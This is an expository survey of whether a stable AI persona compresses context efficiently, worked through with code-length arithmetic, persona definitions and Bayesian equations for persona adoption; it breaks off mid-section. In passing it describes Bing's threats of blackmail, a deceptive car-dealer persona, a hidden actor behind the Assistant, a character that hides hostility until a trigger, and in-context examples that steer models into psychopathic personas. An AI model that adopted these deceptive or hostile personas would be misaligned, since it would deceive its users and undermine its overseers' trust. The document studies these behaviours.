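# Is a stable persona an efficient compression of context, and what follows for alignment?

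## Language models, their characters, and the question

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these networks, but their users encounter something more like a correspondent, with steady manners and fairly settled views about what it should and should not do. Researchers call such a character a persona. The same network can also write as many other characters, such as Abraham Lincoln or a rogue computer from a film, if the input text prompts it to.

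One explanation for the steadiness is that a single character may be the most compact summary of a long text. One speaker's sentences tend to be consistent with each other, so a model that has worked out who is speaking can predict what comes next more accurately. This complicates AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. If a chatbot stays in character because that character summarizes the text compactly, it might switch to a different character once enough of the text fits that one better.

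### From predicting text to holding a conversation

A language model predicts text one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or an emoji, and all the tokens so far make up the context. The network computes P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), the probability of the next token given the context. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes how a program uses these probabilities to generate text. The program draws one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the context and runs the network again. A long answer takes a few hundred rounds. Because the network's own output joins the context, a sentence that is out of character affects the probabilities of the tokens that follow.

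Developers first train the network on a very large body of text, adjusting its internal weights so that it gives higher probability to the tokens that follow. This stage is called pre-training, and it produces a base model. Predicting text well takes much more than grammar. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a worked solution to 347 × 28, which a network can hardly continue correctly without some method for multiplying. It also includes a story, written partly by the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a vice-president's post. David has wanted the same post for months. He weighs friendship against ambition and writes a lukewarm reference. To continue a story like that, a network needs some model of what each character knows and wants.

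A base model will also continue a dialogue if the context is written as one. For example, a script might have a speaker labelled "Human" ask for a one-stanza poem, a speaker labelled "Assistant" supply it, and the Human ask for another in Spanish, then break off just after the next "Assistant" label. The likely continuation is a poem in Spanish, so the base model tends to write one. It does this because scripts of this sort contain helpful replies, not because its training rewarded it for being helpful. If the script broke off after the label "Human" instead, the base model would make up the next request.

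Post-training is all the later training that turns a base model into a product. Developers give the network good replies to imitate, or they use reinforcement learning, letting the network write replies and reinforcing the ones that score well. Nearly all of this material is dialogue between a user and the Assistant, the character whose turns the finished chatbot writes. The Assistant is distinct from the network, much as a narrator is distinct from the novelist. It may also differ from the intended Assistant, the character its developer had in mind.

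The difference between the network and the Assistant is visible when the chat format is missing. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6, a post-trained model, a request for a poem about cats, without labelling the speakers. The model continued the text as though the request were part of a programmer's notebook file, and produced several lines of the file's settings instead of a poem.

A language model computes long lists of numbers, its activations, as it turns the context into probabilities. In current designs a running list, the residual stream, passes from layer to layer, and researchers look there for traces of character. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) describes an early example, a 2017 experiment in which Radford and colleagues trained a network on the text of 82 million Amazon reviews, without the star ratings. One number out of 4,096 tracked whether the reviewer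 liked the product, and it predicted whether the rating was positive or negative with 92 per cent accuracy. When the researchers held that number at its highest or lowest value, the network wrote favourable or hostile reviews. Researchers now call this kind of intervention steering, and they usually add a vector to the activations instead of fixing one number.

### How predictors came to look like simulators

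The idea that a predictor of human text must model the people who write it is slightly older than ChatGPT. Shanahan and colleagues credit much of their vocabulary to janus, a pseudonymous writer who in September 2022 described the trained network as a simulator and the characters in its output as simulacra. This distinction lets us say that a character has goals without saying that the network does.

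Andreas reached a similar view three months later and tested it on an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe a set of propositions A, a third believe a different set B, and the rest believe everything in both, even where the sets contradict each other. Each article has a single, unnamed author. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and trained a small network to predict them. Of the articles the network then produced, 31 per cent fitted an A author, 33 per cent fitted a B author, and 36 per cent fitted only an author who believed both. If the network had drawn each proposition independently from the combined pool, only about one article in 500 would have kept to a single set, assuming the two sets are equally long and do not overlap.

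The activations also encoded the author's identity. A linear readout (a weighted sum of the activations) recovered it from the fifth token with 98 per cent accuracy. When Andreas started the network from the average internal state of A articles, it produced A-type text 89 per cent of the time.

The toy example favors the theory because it has only three kinds of author, who only list beliefs. As Andreas concedes, real collections also contain text written without any particular intention and text produced by automatic processes. Models of the time also lost coherence easily. In one GPT-3 sample, the narrator says that she never ate grilled cheese before her mother died, but also that her mother always made it for her.

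Lin and colleagues, in work that Andreas surveys, tested a real model on questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. Under an ordinary prompt, about 38 per cent of its answers were truthful. A preface attributing the answers to a careful Professor Smith raised the figure to 58 per cent, and a preface full of conspiracy theories lowered it to below 20. Although neither preface gave any information about the questions, the implied author made a large difference to what the model wrote. Still, 42 per cent of the answers attributed to Professor Smith were wrong, and the choice of author can't explain those errors if the model lacks the knowledge.

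Shanahan and colleagues added that a chatbot playing twenty questions need not commit to an object, as a person would. When told to think of an object without naming it, the chatbot produces answers that fit its earlier ones. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it may name a different object that fits just as well. They note that a private scratchpad where the model writes down its choice would remove this effect. Many current models have one. They treat character in the same way. A conversation begins with a distribution over possible characters, and each exchange narrows it, so the model is more like an improvising actor than one who has studied a part.

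They confined all this to base models, and warned that under reinforcement learning the line between simulator and simulacra might start to break down. How far it has broken down is disputed. One commenter on Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Case for Model Persona Research* argues that the simulator picture now hinders clear thinking. Today's models spend much of their training acting and then seeing the results, and the commenter expects this loop to produce a self-model and some form of agency. Such a model could still play any part, as people can, but it would have one central character of its own. Marks and colleagues lean the other way. Post-training grew substantially during 2025, but their unmeasured impression from working with the models daily is that thinking of the Assistant as a character did not become a worse guide to its behaviour.

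### What counts as a persona

Three working definitions are in circulation.

- Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with AI and large-scale suffering, defines personas loosely as collections of correlated propensities. The traits go together in the training text, so a model that shows some of them is likely to show the rest.
- A contributor to a forum exchange on the question *What is a good mathematical framing for ‘personas’?* proposed counting every distinct process that generated part of the training text, provided that telling it apart reduces perplexity. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a predictor faces at each step.
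- Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, treat a persona as a hidden source and the statements it would make as samples from that source. A persona is then a distribution over statements.

The encyclopedia example illustrates the perplexity condition. Suppose A and B each contain fifty propositions, with none in common, and an article is equally likely to open with any of the hundred. Telling the predictor that an A author is writing leaves only fifty possibilities. This halves the perplexity and reduces the code length, the number of bits needed to record the text, by one bit for that proposition.

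Treating a persona as a distribution makes it measurable. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) represents each persona by a thousand questions of the form "would you say this?" The in-character answer is Yes for half of them and No for the other half. The personas include psychopathy, narcissism and the belief that life has no meaning. The probabilities a model gives to Yes and No then show how far it has adopted the persona. *PICLe* (2024), a method for drawing a chosen persona out of a model, goes further and writes the model's whole output as a weighted mixture, P = Σ α_φ P_φ, where P_φ is the distribution for persona φ and α_φ is its weight.

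The mixture formula alone implies very little. A fair coin gives the same odds on a single toss as a coin drawn at random from a box holding one two-headed and one two-tailed coin. Only repeated tosses of the same coin can distinguish the two cases, because a coin from the box always lands the same way. Personas are like the coins in the box in that statements by one source resemble each other. This correlation makes personas more than a notational device, and the first definition centres on it.

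An encyclopedia's voice is a good first test. The forum user who proposed the perplexity definition says that "wikipedia article" is a persona under it, which is right because knowing the genre greatly improves prediction. As a bundle of propensities, the voice is thin, with a neutral tone, no "I" and hardly any aims. A list of Yes/No questions would miss it almost entirely, because a house style governs wording more than content. The voice is also at a different level from the individual authors, since every article in Andreas's encyclopedia has the same form, whatever its author believes. The proposer later narrowed the definition for a related reason. An automatic weather station also generates distinctive text, but "persona" seemed too human a word for it, so only processes that resemble a person or an agent should count.

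Another commenter on Center on Long-Term Risk's post raises a harder case, chat logs with the usernames removed. Suppose an A believer and a B believer, with the same equal and separate creeds, are arguing, and each message comes from one or the other at random. Without the names, their log has exactly the same statistics as an article by a single author who believes both, so no predictor could tell the two cases apart. If a persona is a distribution over statements, then two consistent people and one self-contradicting person are the same persona, and the perplexity test gives no reason to separate them. Real logs usually contain clues, such as spelling habits or one message answering another, and a predictor does better by keeping track of several speakers. But the example shows that the character a model infers need not match anyone who existed.

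Then there is the liar. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a base model with a prompt to play a dishonest car dealer. One buyer knows the mileage but not the age of the car, and the other knows the age but not the mileage. The dealer should lie to the first about the age and to the second about the mileage. No fixed list of statements describes this character, because the same question gets a true answer from it in one conversation and a false one in the other. The distribution has to depend on who is listening and what they know, and by then it has become a propensity: deceive wherever the listener cannot check. (One can catch the dealer, they point out, by playing both buyers in separate conversations.)

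The liar could also be a role played by an actor. While the actor stays in the part, actor and liar produce identical text, so no method that uses only that text can distinguish them. Marks and colleagues distinguish an actor who sets private aims aside while performing from one who lets them change the part, for example by making Hamlet argue for better pay for actors. Only the second kind would make the Assistant's traits a poor guide to its behaviour. The bundle definition allows for the difference, since a propensity can exist before it shows in behaviour, but it doesn't provide a way to find a hidden actor.

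A persona, or character, is a bundle of correlated traits, aims and habits of speech that a model can produce text from. This is the most useful meaning of the word, provided it is restricted to person-like sources. Researchers can measure a persona using distributions over statements, and there is reason to expect networks to learn personas because doing so improves prediction.

### Stable in what way, and stable at what

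*Concrete research ideas on AI personas*, a follow-up to the Center on Long-Term Risk post, calls a persona stable when the model sticks robustly to the same propensities. This definition doesn't specify which changes the propensities must withstand. We need to separate three cases, because a persona can be stable in one and unstable in another.

The opening prompt of a conversation usually gives only a short description of the Assistant, and anything said afterwards can extend or overwrite it. Persona drift is movement away from the starting character during the conversation. Microsoft's Bing chatbot became the best-known early example in February 2023, when some conversations ended in threats of blackmail or declarations of love. An Assistant can also change its voice without drifting from its character, as when it writes a villain's lines for a user's novel and then goes back to discussing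 the plot.

A model's weights stay the same across conversations, but each conversation starts with a new context. *On the functional self of LLMs*, a 2025 research proposal, asks whether anything persistent lies beneath the roles a model can adopt and drop. It considers three possibilities: the model has a self that differs from the Assistant, it has fully internalised the Assistant, or it has only personas, with the Assistant as the default. The proposal notes that models give different answers about their goals and values in formats that post-training did not cover, and takes this as a hint of the first possibility.

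A test by Marks and colleagues shows that Assistant-like preferences can appear outside the Assistant's turns. They wrote a message in the user's voice that offered Claude Sonnet 4.5 one of two tasks, depending on a coin flip. Heads meant a probability puzzle, a kind of task the model prefers, and tails meant a script for poisoning a city's water supply. The message broke off just before the result, and the model had to continue the user's sentence. It wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across fifty variants, it kept favouring the result that led to its preferred task, while the base model typically stayed near even odds. This finding fits an internalised Assistant and a separate self with the same tastes equally well.

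Comparing conversations also requires deciding what has to stay the same. *Concrete research ideas on AI personas* lists several candidates for the identity of an AI character: the weights, the current context, the two together, or something broader, such as "Claude" across all its versions. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks one model can have several characters and some characters appear in more than one model.

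Further training is a separate threat to a character because it changes the model's weights. A character that survives many hostile messages may not survive a short round of fine-tuning, which is extra training on a small, specialised set of examples. *Concrete research ideas on AI personas* lists two related open problems. One is whether long reinforcement learning wears a character away, and the other is the effect of mixed signals, as when two teams write training replies in the voices of two different assistants. The post predicts that mixed signals would cause tension and erratic behaviour. A commenter replies that language models are best at keeping characters apart, so the network would probably learn both and switch between them, which the developers would not want either.

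A character can be stable in any of these ways without being good. The car dealer is perfectly consistent, and an A author may be consistently wrong. Bigelow and colleagues can use psychopathy as a test persona because its answers are consistent with one another. Any stable character, good or bad, has one safety advantage, which is that its behaviour during testing is a better guide to its behaviour in use. But a bad character that resists pressure will also resist correction, and the Center on Long-Term Risk worries in particular about malicious traits such as sadism or spite in powerful systems. When *On the functional self of LLMs* calls a fully internalised Assistant great news, it assumes that post-training produced the Assistant its developers intended.

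### Three questions in one

Whether a stable persona is an efficient compression of context is partly a question about text, and it would make sense even if neural networks didn't exist. It asks whether naming one character saves more bits than it uses, compared with naming several or none. For a long monologue, it probably does. For a chat log without names, it depends on how many clues the speakers leave.

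Networks may not work this way, since a network could predict well by learning many local patterns in text without estimating who is speaking. Shanahan and colleagues deliberately took no position on whether characters exist as such inside a network. The linear readout from Andreas's toy network suggests that they can, but we need separate evidence for large models, from their behaviour and activations.

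If both answers are yes, the remaining question is which character the model adopts. Post-training makes the Assistant the likely choice at first, but the context of a particular conversation may fit another character better. Reinforcement learning may also favour behaviour that belongs to no character. This question matters most for alignment, because the bits saved by adopting a character do not depend on whether the developer intended that character.

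## When one character is the shortest description of a text

To tell whether naming a character shortens the description of a text, we need a way to count bits. Claude Shannon provided one in 1948. An ideal code uses −log₂ p bits for a message of probability p, and no code can do better on average. A token with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and one with probability 1/1,024 takes ten.

*Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) describes how to turn any next-token predictor into such a code. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first tokens in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps the piece that belongs to the actual token, divides that piece among the possible second tokens, and continues to the end of the text. The width of the final interval equals the probability of the whole text, so a binary number of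 about −log₂ P(text) digits can identify that interval. Anyone with the same predictor can repeat the divisions and recover the text. In the paper's example, the first letter of "AIXI" narrows the interval to 0–0.45, the second to 0.09–0.36, and seven binary digits encode the whole word.

Developers train language models to minimise the average of −log p over the training text, where p is the probability the model gives each token. This average, the loss, is also the code length per token, so a lower loss means a shorter code. This holds however the network computes the probabilities, so a low loss alone is not evidence that the network represents characters.

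### Naming a character once

Suppose a predictor has a list of characters. Each character c has a prior probability p(c), and p(x | c) is the probability that c would write the text x. The predictor's probability for the text is a weighted sum over the list, P(x) = Σ p(c) p(x | c). No term in the sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any single term. Taking −log₂ of both sides gives the mixture bound, which holds for every character on the list:

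−log₂ P(x) ≤ −log₂ p(c) − log₂ p(x | c)

The last term is the code length of the text for a reader who already knows that c is writing. The term before it is the number of bits needed to name c, which doesn't depend on the length of the text. *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (Koolen and de Rooij, 2013) adds a limit in the other direction, that the mixture never gives a shorter code than the best single character. Both limits hold wherever the text came from. Nobody has to announce the character, because the extra bits accumulate over the early tokens, while several characters are still plausible.

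Naming one of 1,024 equally likely characters takes 10 bits. Suppose that knowing the character saves 0.05 bits per token compared with a predictor that ignores who is writing. The savings equal those 10 bits after 200 tokens, and after 2,000 tokens the description is 90 bits shorter.

The illustrative figure of 0.05 bits is about the right size. *Exploring the Value of Personalized Word Embeddings* (2020) reports a perplexity of 65.53 for a recurrent network, an older type of language model. Fitting the network's word vectors to each author lowered this to 62.43, a saving of 0.07 bits per token. Doubling the size of the ordinary vectors instead lowered it to 64.21 without any information about the author, so perhaps only 0.04 bits came from knowing the author. At these rates, saving 10 bits would take about 140 to 250 tokens. The saving is only about one per cent of the six bits used per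 token. A simpler variant with a single vector for each user did worse than the baseline, at 66.70.

The saving grows with the length of the text only in comparison with a predictor that never infers who is writing. A predictor that does infer it needs at most 10 extra bits when the writer isn't specified, or 0.01 bits per token over 1,000 tokens. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) investigates why putting a text's web address or style in front of it during pre-training had improved performance on some tasks without consistently reducing the average loss. The small saving per token may be one reason. In experiments with artificial grammars, the technique improved performance when the prompt was long enough to reveal the text's hidden properties and worsened it when the prompt was too short.

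### The cost of changing speaker

A text can also change speaker partway through. Koolen and de Rooij analyse a method called Fixed Share, which Herbster and Warmuth devised for this situation. Before each new token there is a probability α that the predictor drops the current character and draws another from the whole list. For a text of t tokens in m stretches, with k equally likely characters, the cost of recording who speaks when is

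m log₂ k + (m − 1) log₂ (1/α) + (t − m) log₂ (1/(1 − α))

Let k be 1,024 and α be 0.001. Each change of speaker takes about 20 bits, 10 to name the new character and 10 to record that a change happened at that point. Keeping the same character takes only 0.0014 bits per token. If the new character saves 0.2 bits per token compared with the old one, the switch breaks even after 100 tokens. A digression of 50 tokens would save only 10 bits, so the shorter description is that the first character briefly said something untypical. If the first character then returns, the second switch takes another 20 bits, and the interruption has to last 200 tokens before recording it shortens the description.

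The description length also depends on α, the probability that the predictor assigns to a switch at each token. If α were 0.1, a switch would take only 13 bits to encode, but each token without a switch would take 0.15 bits. That is three times the 0.05 bits per token saved by knowing the character, so tracking a constant speaker would no longer shorten the description. At α = 1, the predictor draws a new character for every token and makes no use of earlier ones. A similar rule, which draws a new character for each message, is right for the unlabelled argument between an A believer and a B believer.

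Real text often signals a change of character. In a script, the label "Human" makes a change of speaker nearly certain, and if only two people are talking, recording the change takes hardly any bits. Koolen and de Rooij also consider lists in which switches mostly lead to similar predictors. If a character has only eight likely successors, naming the next one takes 3 bits instead of 10. On such a list, a text that moves to a neighbouring character has a shorter description than one that jumps to a remote character, although in a long series of small moves, each move adds to the length.

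A single character can be the shortest description of a conversation that appears to contain two. Suppose the speaker is polite for 1,000 tokens and hostile for the next 1,000. Describing the speaker as two ordinary characters takes 30 bits, 10 for the first and 20 for the switch. A character who hides hostility until a particular cue might have a prior probability of one in a million, so naming it takes 20 bits. If it predicts both halves as well as the two ordinary characters do, and the cue explains the timing, it is the shorter description by 10 bits. If its prior were one in a trillion, naming it would take 40 bits, and the two ordinary characters would be shorter.

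A constant character is the shortest description only of text that reads as if one character wrote it. Several authors may produce such text by following the same house style, and a single author may fail to if their manner keeps changing. A developer's intentions can affect which description is shortest only through the prior.

### Corpus, context and fine-tuning data

The characters and their probabilities were given in these calculations, but a real network has to learn them. Three things can be compressed here, and the case for a stable character is different for each.

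Pre-training compresses a corpus into weights. *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (2025) counts both the bits needed to describe the model and the bits needed to encode the data with it. The model's description can be very large. Delétang and colleagues used Llama 2, a model with 7 billion parameters, to compress a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9 per cent of its original size, against 23 per cent for LZMA2, a conventional compressor. When they included the weights, at two bytes each, the total came to 1,409 per cent. At the same compression rates, Llama 2 with its weights would beat LZMA2 only after about 100 gigabytes of text. A pre-training corpus has a great many authors, so pre-training saves bits by storing many characters and what they have in common, and there is little reason to store just one.

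The model then compresses the context into activations while it processes a text. *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (Elmoznino, Marty et al., 2024) shows that the total next-token loss over a sequence equals the sequence's prequential code length. A prequential code encodes each item with a model fitted only to the items before it. The code doesn't include a separate description of the fitted model, but a complicated model takes longer to learn and predicts badly in the meantime, which lengthens the code. In the paper's account, the weights hold the learning procedure, and the activations hold whatever the network has learned from the context so far.

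One task was based on the code-breaking game Mastermind. Each sequence had its own secret code of eight digits, and the network saw a series of guesses with their scores. The weights could store a way of working out codes, but not the code for a new game, which the network had to infer from the context. A persona in a conversation is like the secret code, except that the weights already contain many likely candidates. The claim that a stable persona is an efficient compression of context is about this kind of inference, and the result of the inference is lost when the conversation ends.

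Fine-tuning compresses a smaller set of examples into a change of weights that persists in all later conversations. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) describes the minimum description length principle, under which the best model is the one that minimizes the bits needed to describe the model plus the bits needed to describe the data given the model. In fine-tuning, the original network is already available, so only the change needs describing. Suppose there are 1,000 training replies, all by one character with a prior of 1/1,024. Identifying the character separately in each reply takes 10 bits, or 10,000 in all. If a change of weights raises the prior to 1/2, the total falls to 1,000 bits, so the change shortens the overall description if it takes fewer than 9,000 bits to describe.

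This is one reason fine-tuning might make one character more likely in general instead of teaching many separate replies. The argument is weaker than the one about context. Ordinary training measures only the loss on the examples, so it may not find the shortest update. The argument also doesn't carry over directly to reinforcement learning, which has no fixed text to encode.

### Does a transformer need a summary?

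A summary of the context is a sufficient statistic if, once we know it, the rest of the context doesn't help us predict what follows. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) calls such a summary a belief state. It must be enough to predict all the future text, not just the next token.

Teoh and colleagues' main objection to the compression story is that the transformer, the network design behind current language models, has no built-in pressure to compress earlier text. A recurrent network has to fit everything it retains from earlier text into a state of fixed size. A transformer has no such pressure because it keeps activations for every earlier token and uses a mechanism called attention to look up the ones it needs. If a letter begins "Dear Margaret", the activations in the third paragraph need not include her name, because the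 network can look it up if the name comes up again. In the same way, it could look up a speaker's earlier sarcastic remarks without ever storing the fact that the speaker is sarcastic.

*The Belief State Transformer* (2024) proves that, for some distributions of text, a next-token predictor can be correct even though its final activations are not a belief state, meaning a summary of the context that is sufficient to predict the rest of the text. Next-token training therefore doesn't guarantee that a network learns such a summary, but the theorem doesn't establish how often networks learn one anyway.

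Teoh and colleagues tested this with 91 million random taxi routes through Manhattan. Their ordinary transformer always chose a legal next turn. Once a route reaches a junction, only the junction and the destination matter for the rest of the trip, but when two routes shared both, the transformer gave identical continuations only 65 per cent of the time. Its activations effectively used 160 dimensions. A transformer also trained to make its own next state predictable effectively used 53, and its continuations matched 71 per cent of the time.

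More compact states did not shorten the code for ordinary text. Teoh and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, and the extra objective raised perplexity from 10.52 to 10.83. This added 0.04 bits per token, about as much as the older recurrent network saved when it was given the author's identity. A different method or a longer training run might remove this increase, but the result counts against the idea that lower prediction loss automatically brings compact summaries.

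A transformer may benefit from representing a character because its weights and computation are limited. It has a fixed number of layers in which to compute each token, and working out each time that the speaker is a sarcastic retired sailor would use some of that capacity. If the network stores the conclusion in the activations of one token, it can retrieve it directly when processing later tokens. This saves computation but not bits, since the original text is available either way. Limited weights could also favour characters, because one general representation of the sailor may take less space than separate rules for how sailors talk about weather, money and illness.

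*Transformers are Multi-State RNNs* (2024) describes a method that keeps only those of a transformer's stored activations that receive the most attention. In some cases it matched the full model while keeping one eighth of the total. For a context of 8,000 tokens, that is still 1,000 tokens' worth of activations, far more than a description of a character would need. The result is evidence that much of the context is dispensable, but not that the remainder is a persona. Andreas's toy encyclopedia provides direct evidence that hidden states can summarise context. However, Yan and colleagues found no compact summary for a language of matched brackets, and say it is an open question which natural texts have one.

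### How much a character leaves out

A character's name can't be a sufficient statistic for most long texts, because it holds too little information. *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy, 2026) estimates how many bits a passage in a book shares with the next passage of equal length. It compares the code length of the second passage with and without the first, then applies a correction designed to give a lower bound. The estimate was 101 bits for passages of 1 KiB (about 250 tokens), 600 bits at 16 KiB, and 1,282 bits at 64 KiB (about 16,000 tokens).

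Choosing one of 1,024 characters supplies only 10 bits, so it can account for at most a tenth of the shared information at the shortest length and less than one per cent at the longest. Choosing from a million characters would supply about 20 bits. A detailed profile of a hundred independent yes-or-no traits could supply 100 bits, but only if every trait affected the text.

A fixed character also can't easily explain how the shared information grows with the length of the text. If there is a finite list of characters, the shared information should stop growing once the text has identified the right one. If the character has a fixed number of adjustable traits, it should grow roughly with the logarithm of the length, according to earlier work by Bialek and Tishby. Lufkin and colleagues found instead that it grew by about half with each doubling in length, without levelling off. In theory,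 no source with a finite number of parameters can sustain this growth indefinitely.

Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, reached a similar conclusion by measuring code length per character. For web pages and Wikipedia, the code length kept falling as the context grew to about 10,000 characters, though for poems it seemed to level off. They considered whether one latent variable shared by the whole text could explain the decline, since a longer context would identify the variable more precisely. But knowing the variable would then have to leave less than half a bit of uncertainty per character. Knowing the speaker's identity does not make text nearly that predictable.

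Latent variables could still explain the pattern if they were much richer than a persona. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) treats the slow fall in code length as the gradual inference of an entire grammar. The theory fits the data equally well over a wide range of settings, so the fit is weak evidence for it.

Much of the remaining information seems to be about subject matter. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that distant text helps most in predicting content words, such as nouns and adjectives, and the first tokens of words. Repeated phrases also had a large effect. A persona summary would omit most of this information. For example, if the earlier text introduced a solicitor called Pemberton, a description of the narrator's temperament would not include the name.

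*L²M* (Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues, 2025) derives that, to model long texts well, a network's stored state must grow at least as fast as the information shared between earlier and later text. A persona summary of fixed size can't meet this condition, but a transformer can, because it stores activations for each token. The most plausible form of the compression claim is therefore that a network uses a small summary of the character and looks up everything else. The summary could be efficient, though not sufficient on its own, if its few bits save many later bits or a lot of repeated computation.

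### What would decide the question

The deciding measurement is how much a persona summary improves prediction once the model already has the recent text. Suppose a model has to predict a new passage from a long document. We could record its code length in three conditions:

- with only the last 500 tokens before the passage;
- with those 500 tokens and a persona summary written from the earlier text;
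- with the entire earlier text.

The drop from the first condition to the third is the total benefit of the older context. Lufkin and colleagues call this a band gain, and their method already measures it. The drop from the first to the second is the part the persona summary recovers. A fair test would also count the bits in the persona summary and compare that summary with an equally long one of the subject matter. A summary of the wrong character would be another control, to check whether any extra description helps. *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?* (2021) offers a template for such tests. It measured the benefit of longer context on Wikipedia, then removed features of the added text one at a time. Deleting function words, or shuffling words within small windows, made little difference.

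Two existing results come close to this measurement. *Beyond Recall* (2026) tested how well a language model could predict a particular person's behaviour from that person's writings. A structured summary about 25 times smaller than the writings gave about 75 per cent of the improvement that the full writings gave. This is good evidence that a compact description can preserve a person's dispositions. But the test measured how well the model predicted behaviour, and names and repeated phrases matter much less for that than for predicting the exact words of a text.

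*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) instead used text that models had written in assigned personas, such as a pirate or a scientist. A model's predictions were more certain when it read the text in the same persona that had written it, and most certain when that persona was the default Assistant. Predictions were less certain when a different model had written the text, even in the same persona, so the persona's name did not fully describe the writer. The study measured the model's own uncertainty, which equals the actual code length on average only if the model's probabilities are accurate.

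The proposed test should give its clearest result where the last 500 tokens reveal little about the speaker, for example just after a long table or a block of program output. If the persona summary recovers much of the older context's benefit there, and the subject summary recovers less, a persona is an efficient compression for predicting text. If the persona summary adds almost nothing, the computational argument becomes weaker too, because storing the character would do little to improve a network's predictions. A small gain after ordinary dialogue would be harder to interpret, since 500 tokens of conversation may be enough to identify the speaker.

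## Inferring the character from the context

Text seldom names its speaker, so a language model has to infer the character from what the speaker has said so far. One theory of how it does this began as an explanation of in-context learning, the ability to learn a task from examples in the context without any change to the weights. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) describes a context that lists Albert Einstein as German and Mahatma Gandhi as Indian, then ends with "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gave the highest probability to "Polish", although nobody had trained it to complete lists of this kind.

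Their explanation is that the sentences of a document share hidden properties. In a short biography, for instance, a nationality tends to follow a name. A network that has to predict biographies learns to recognise one from its first sentences, and the list about Einstein and Gandhi contains the same clues. The speaker's character is another property that sentences share, so the theory extends to personas:

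P(next token | context) = Σ P(next token | c, context) × P(c | context)

The next-token prediction is an average of the predictions under each character c, weighted by the posterior P(c | context). This is the mixture from the code-length calculation, written one token at a time. If one character gains nearly all the posterior probability, the model writes as that character.

### Adding up the evidence

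Bayes' rule is easiest to follow in log odds. For a character c, an alternative c′ and a context x,

log [P(c | x) / P(c′ | x)] = log [P(c) / P(c′)] + log [P(x | c) / P(x | c′)]

The first term on the right is the prior log odds and the second is the evidence. With logarithms to base 2, the evidence is how many bits shorter the code for the text is under c than under c′. A character that takes 10 bits to name starts with log odds of about −10, and the odds become even at the point where naming it begins to shorten the description.

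Xie and colleagues proved that a predictor of this kind settles on the right hidden property as examples accumulate, because each example multiplies the relative weight of every wrong property by a factor below one. The proof is difficult because a list of examples doesn't look like a normal document. After "Albert Einstein was German", a biography would go on to his occupation, not to Gandhi. Jumps from one person to the next are improbable and could mislead the inference, so the theorem requires each example to carry more information about the hidden property than the jumps can obscure. It also assumes that the network has learned its training distribution perfectly, that it has already learned the property, and that the training documents come from simple random sources called hidden Markov models.

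Small networks trained on artificial documents behaved much as the theory predicts, and their ability to learn from examples depended on the documents having a hidden property to infer. The theory does not explain why larger networks learned better from examples than smaller ones with the same pre-training loss. So two models can compress their training text equally well but differ in how well they use the context.

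### An equation for adopting a persona

Bigelow and colleagues applied the idea to released chat models and added steering to it. They filled the context with their yes-or-no persona questions, each followed by the persona's answer. The log odds that the model has adopted the persona, here in natural logarithms, are

log odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

The number b is the prior log odds, before any examples or steering. It is negative for a persona the model would not normally adopt.

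N is the number of examples, and γN^(1−α) is the evidence they supply. If every answer in the context fits the persona and none fits the alternative, then in the simplest theory the evidence is proportional to N. Earlier experiments had found slower growth, so Bigelow and colleagues discount later examples by having the nth example add A/n^α, with α between 0 and 1. The first N terms sum to approximately A/(1−α) × N^(1−α), and γ stands for A/(1−α).

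To make a steering vector, the researchers subtract the average activations for the opposite answers from the average activations for the persona's answers. They then multiply this vector by the steering strength, m, and add the result to the activations at one layer. The term a·m relies on the assumptions that the network represents each concept as a separate direction, nearly at right angles to the others, and that a concept's log odds rise linearly along its direction. If these hold, steering adds the same amount to the log odds whatever the context contains, so Bigelow and colleagues treat it as a change to the prior.

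The persona becomes more likely than not when the log odds pass zero. Setting them to zero and solving for N gives the crossover point:

N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

To illustrate with invented values, let γ = 1, α = 0.5 and m = 0. If b = −6, the persona starts at odds of about 1 to 400, and N* = 6² = 36. The probability of an in-character answer is 12 per cent after 16 examples, 50 per cent after 36 and 88 per cent after 64, so most of the change happens over a fairly short stretch. If b = −12, the starting odds are about 1 to 163,000 and N* = 12² = 144. Making the persona about 400 times less likely at the start therefore delays the crossover by 108 examples, which is not much protection if the context window is long. With b = −6, steering that adds 2 to the log odds lowers the crossover from 36 examples to 16, and steering that subtracts 2 raises it to 64.

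### How well the equation fits

The experiment used the three personas already mentioned, plus Machiavellianism and moral nihilism. Bigelow and colleagues worked mainly with Llama 3.1 8B and repeated the experiment on Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They used 25 context lengths, from 0 to 128 examples, and 29 steering strengths. For each combination, they sampled 100 sequences of examples and averaged the probability of the in-character answer. This gave 725 averages for each model and persona, to which they fitted a, b, γ and α.

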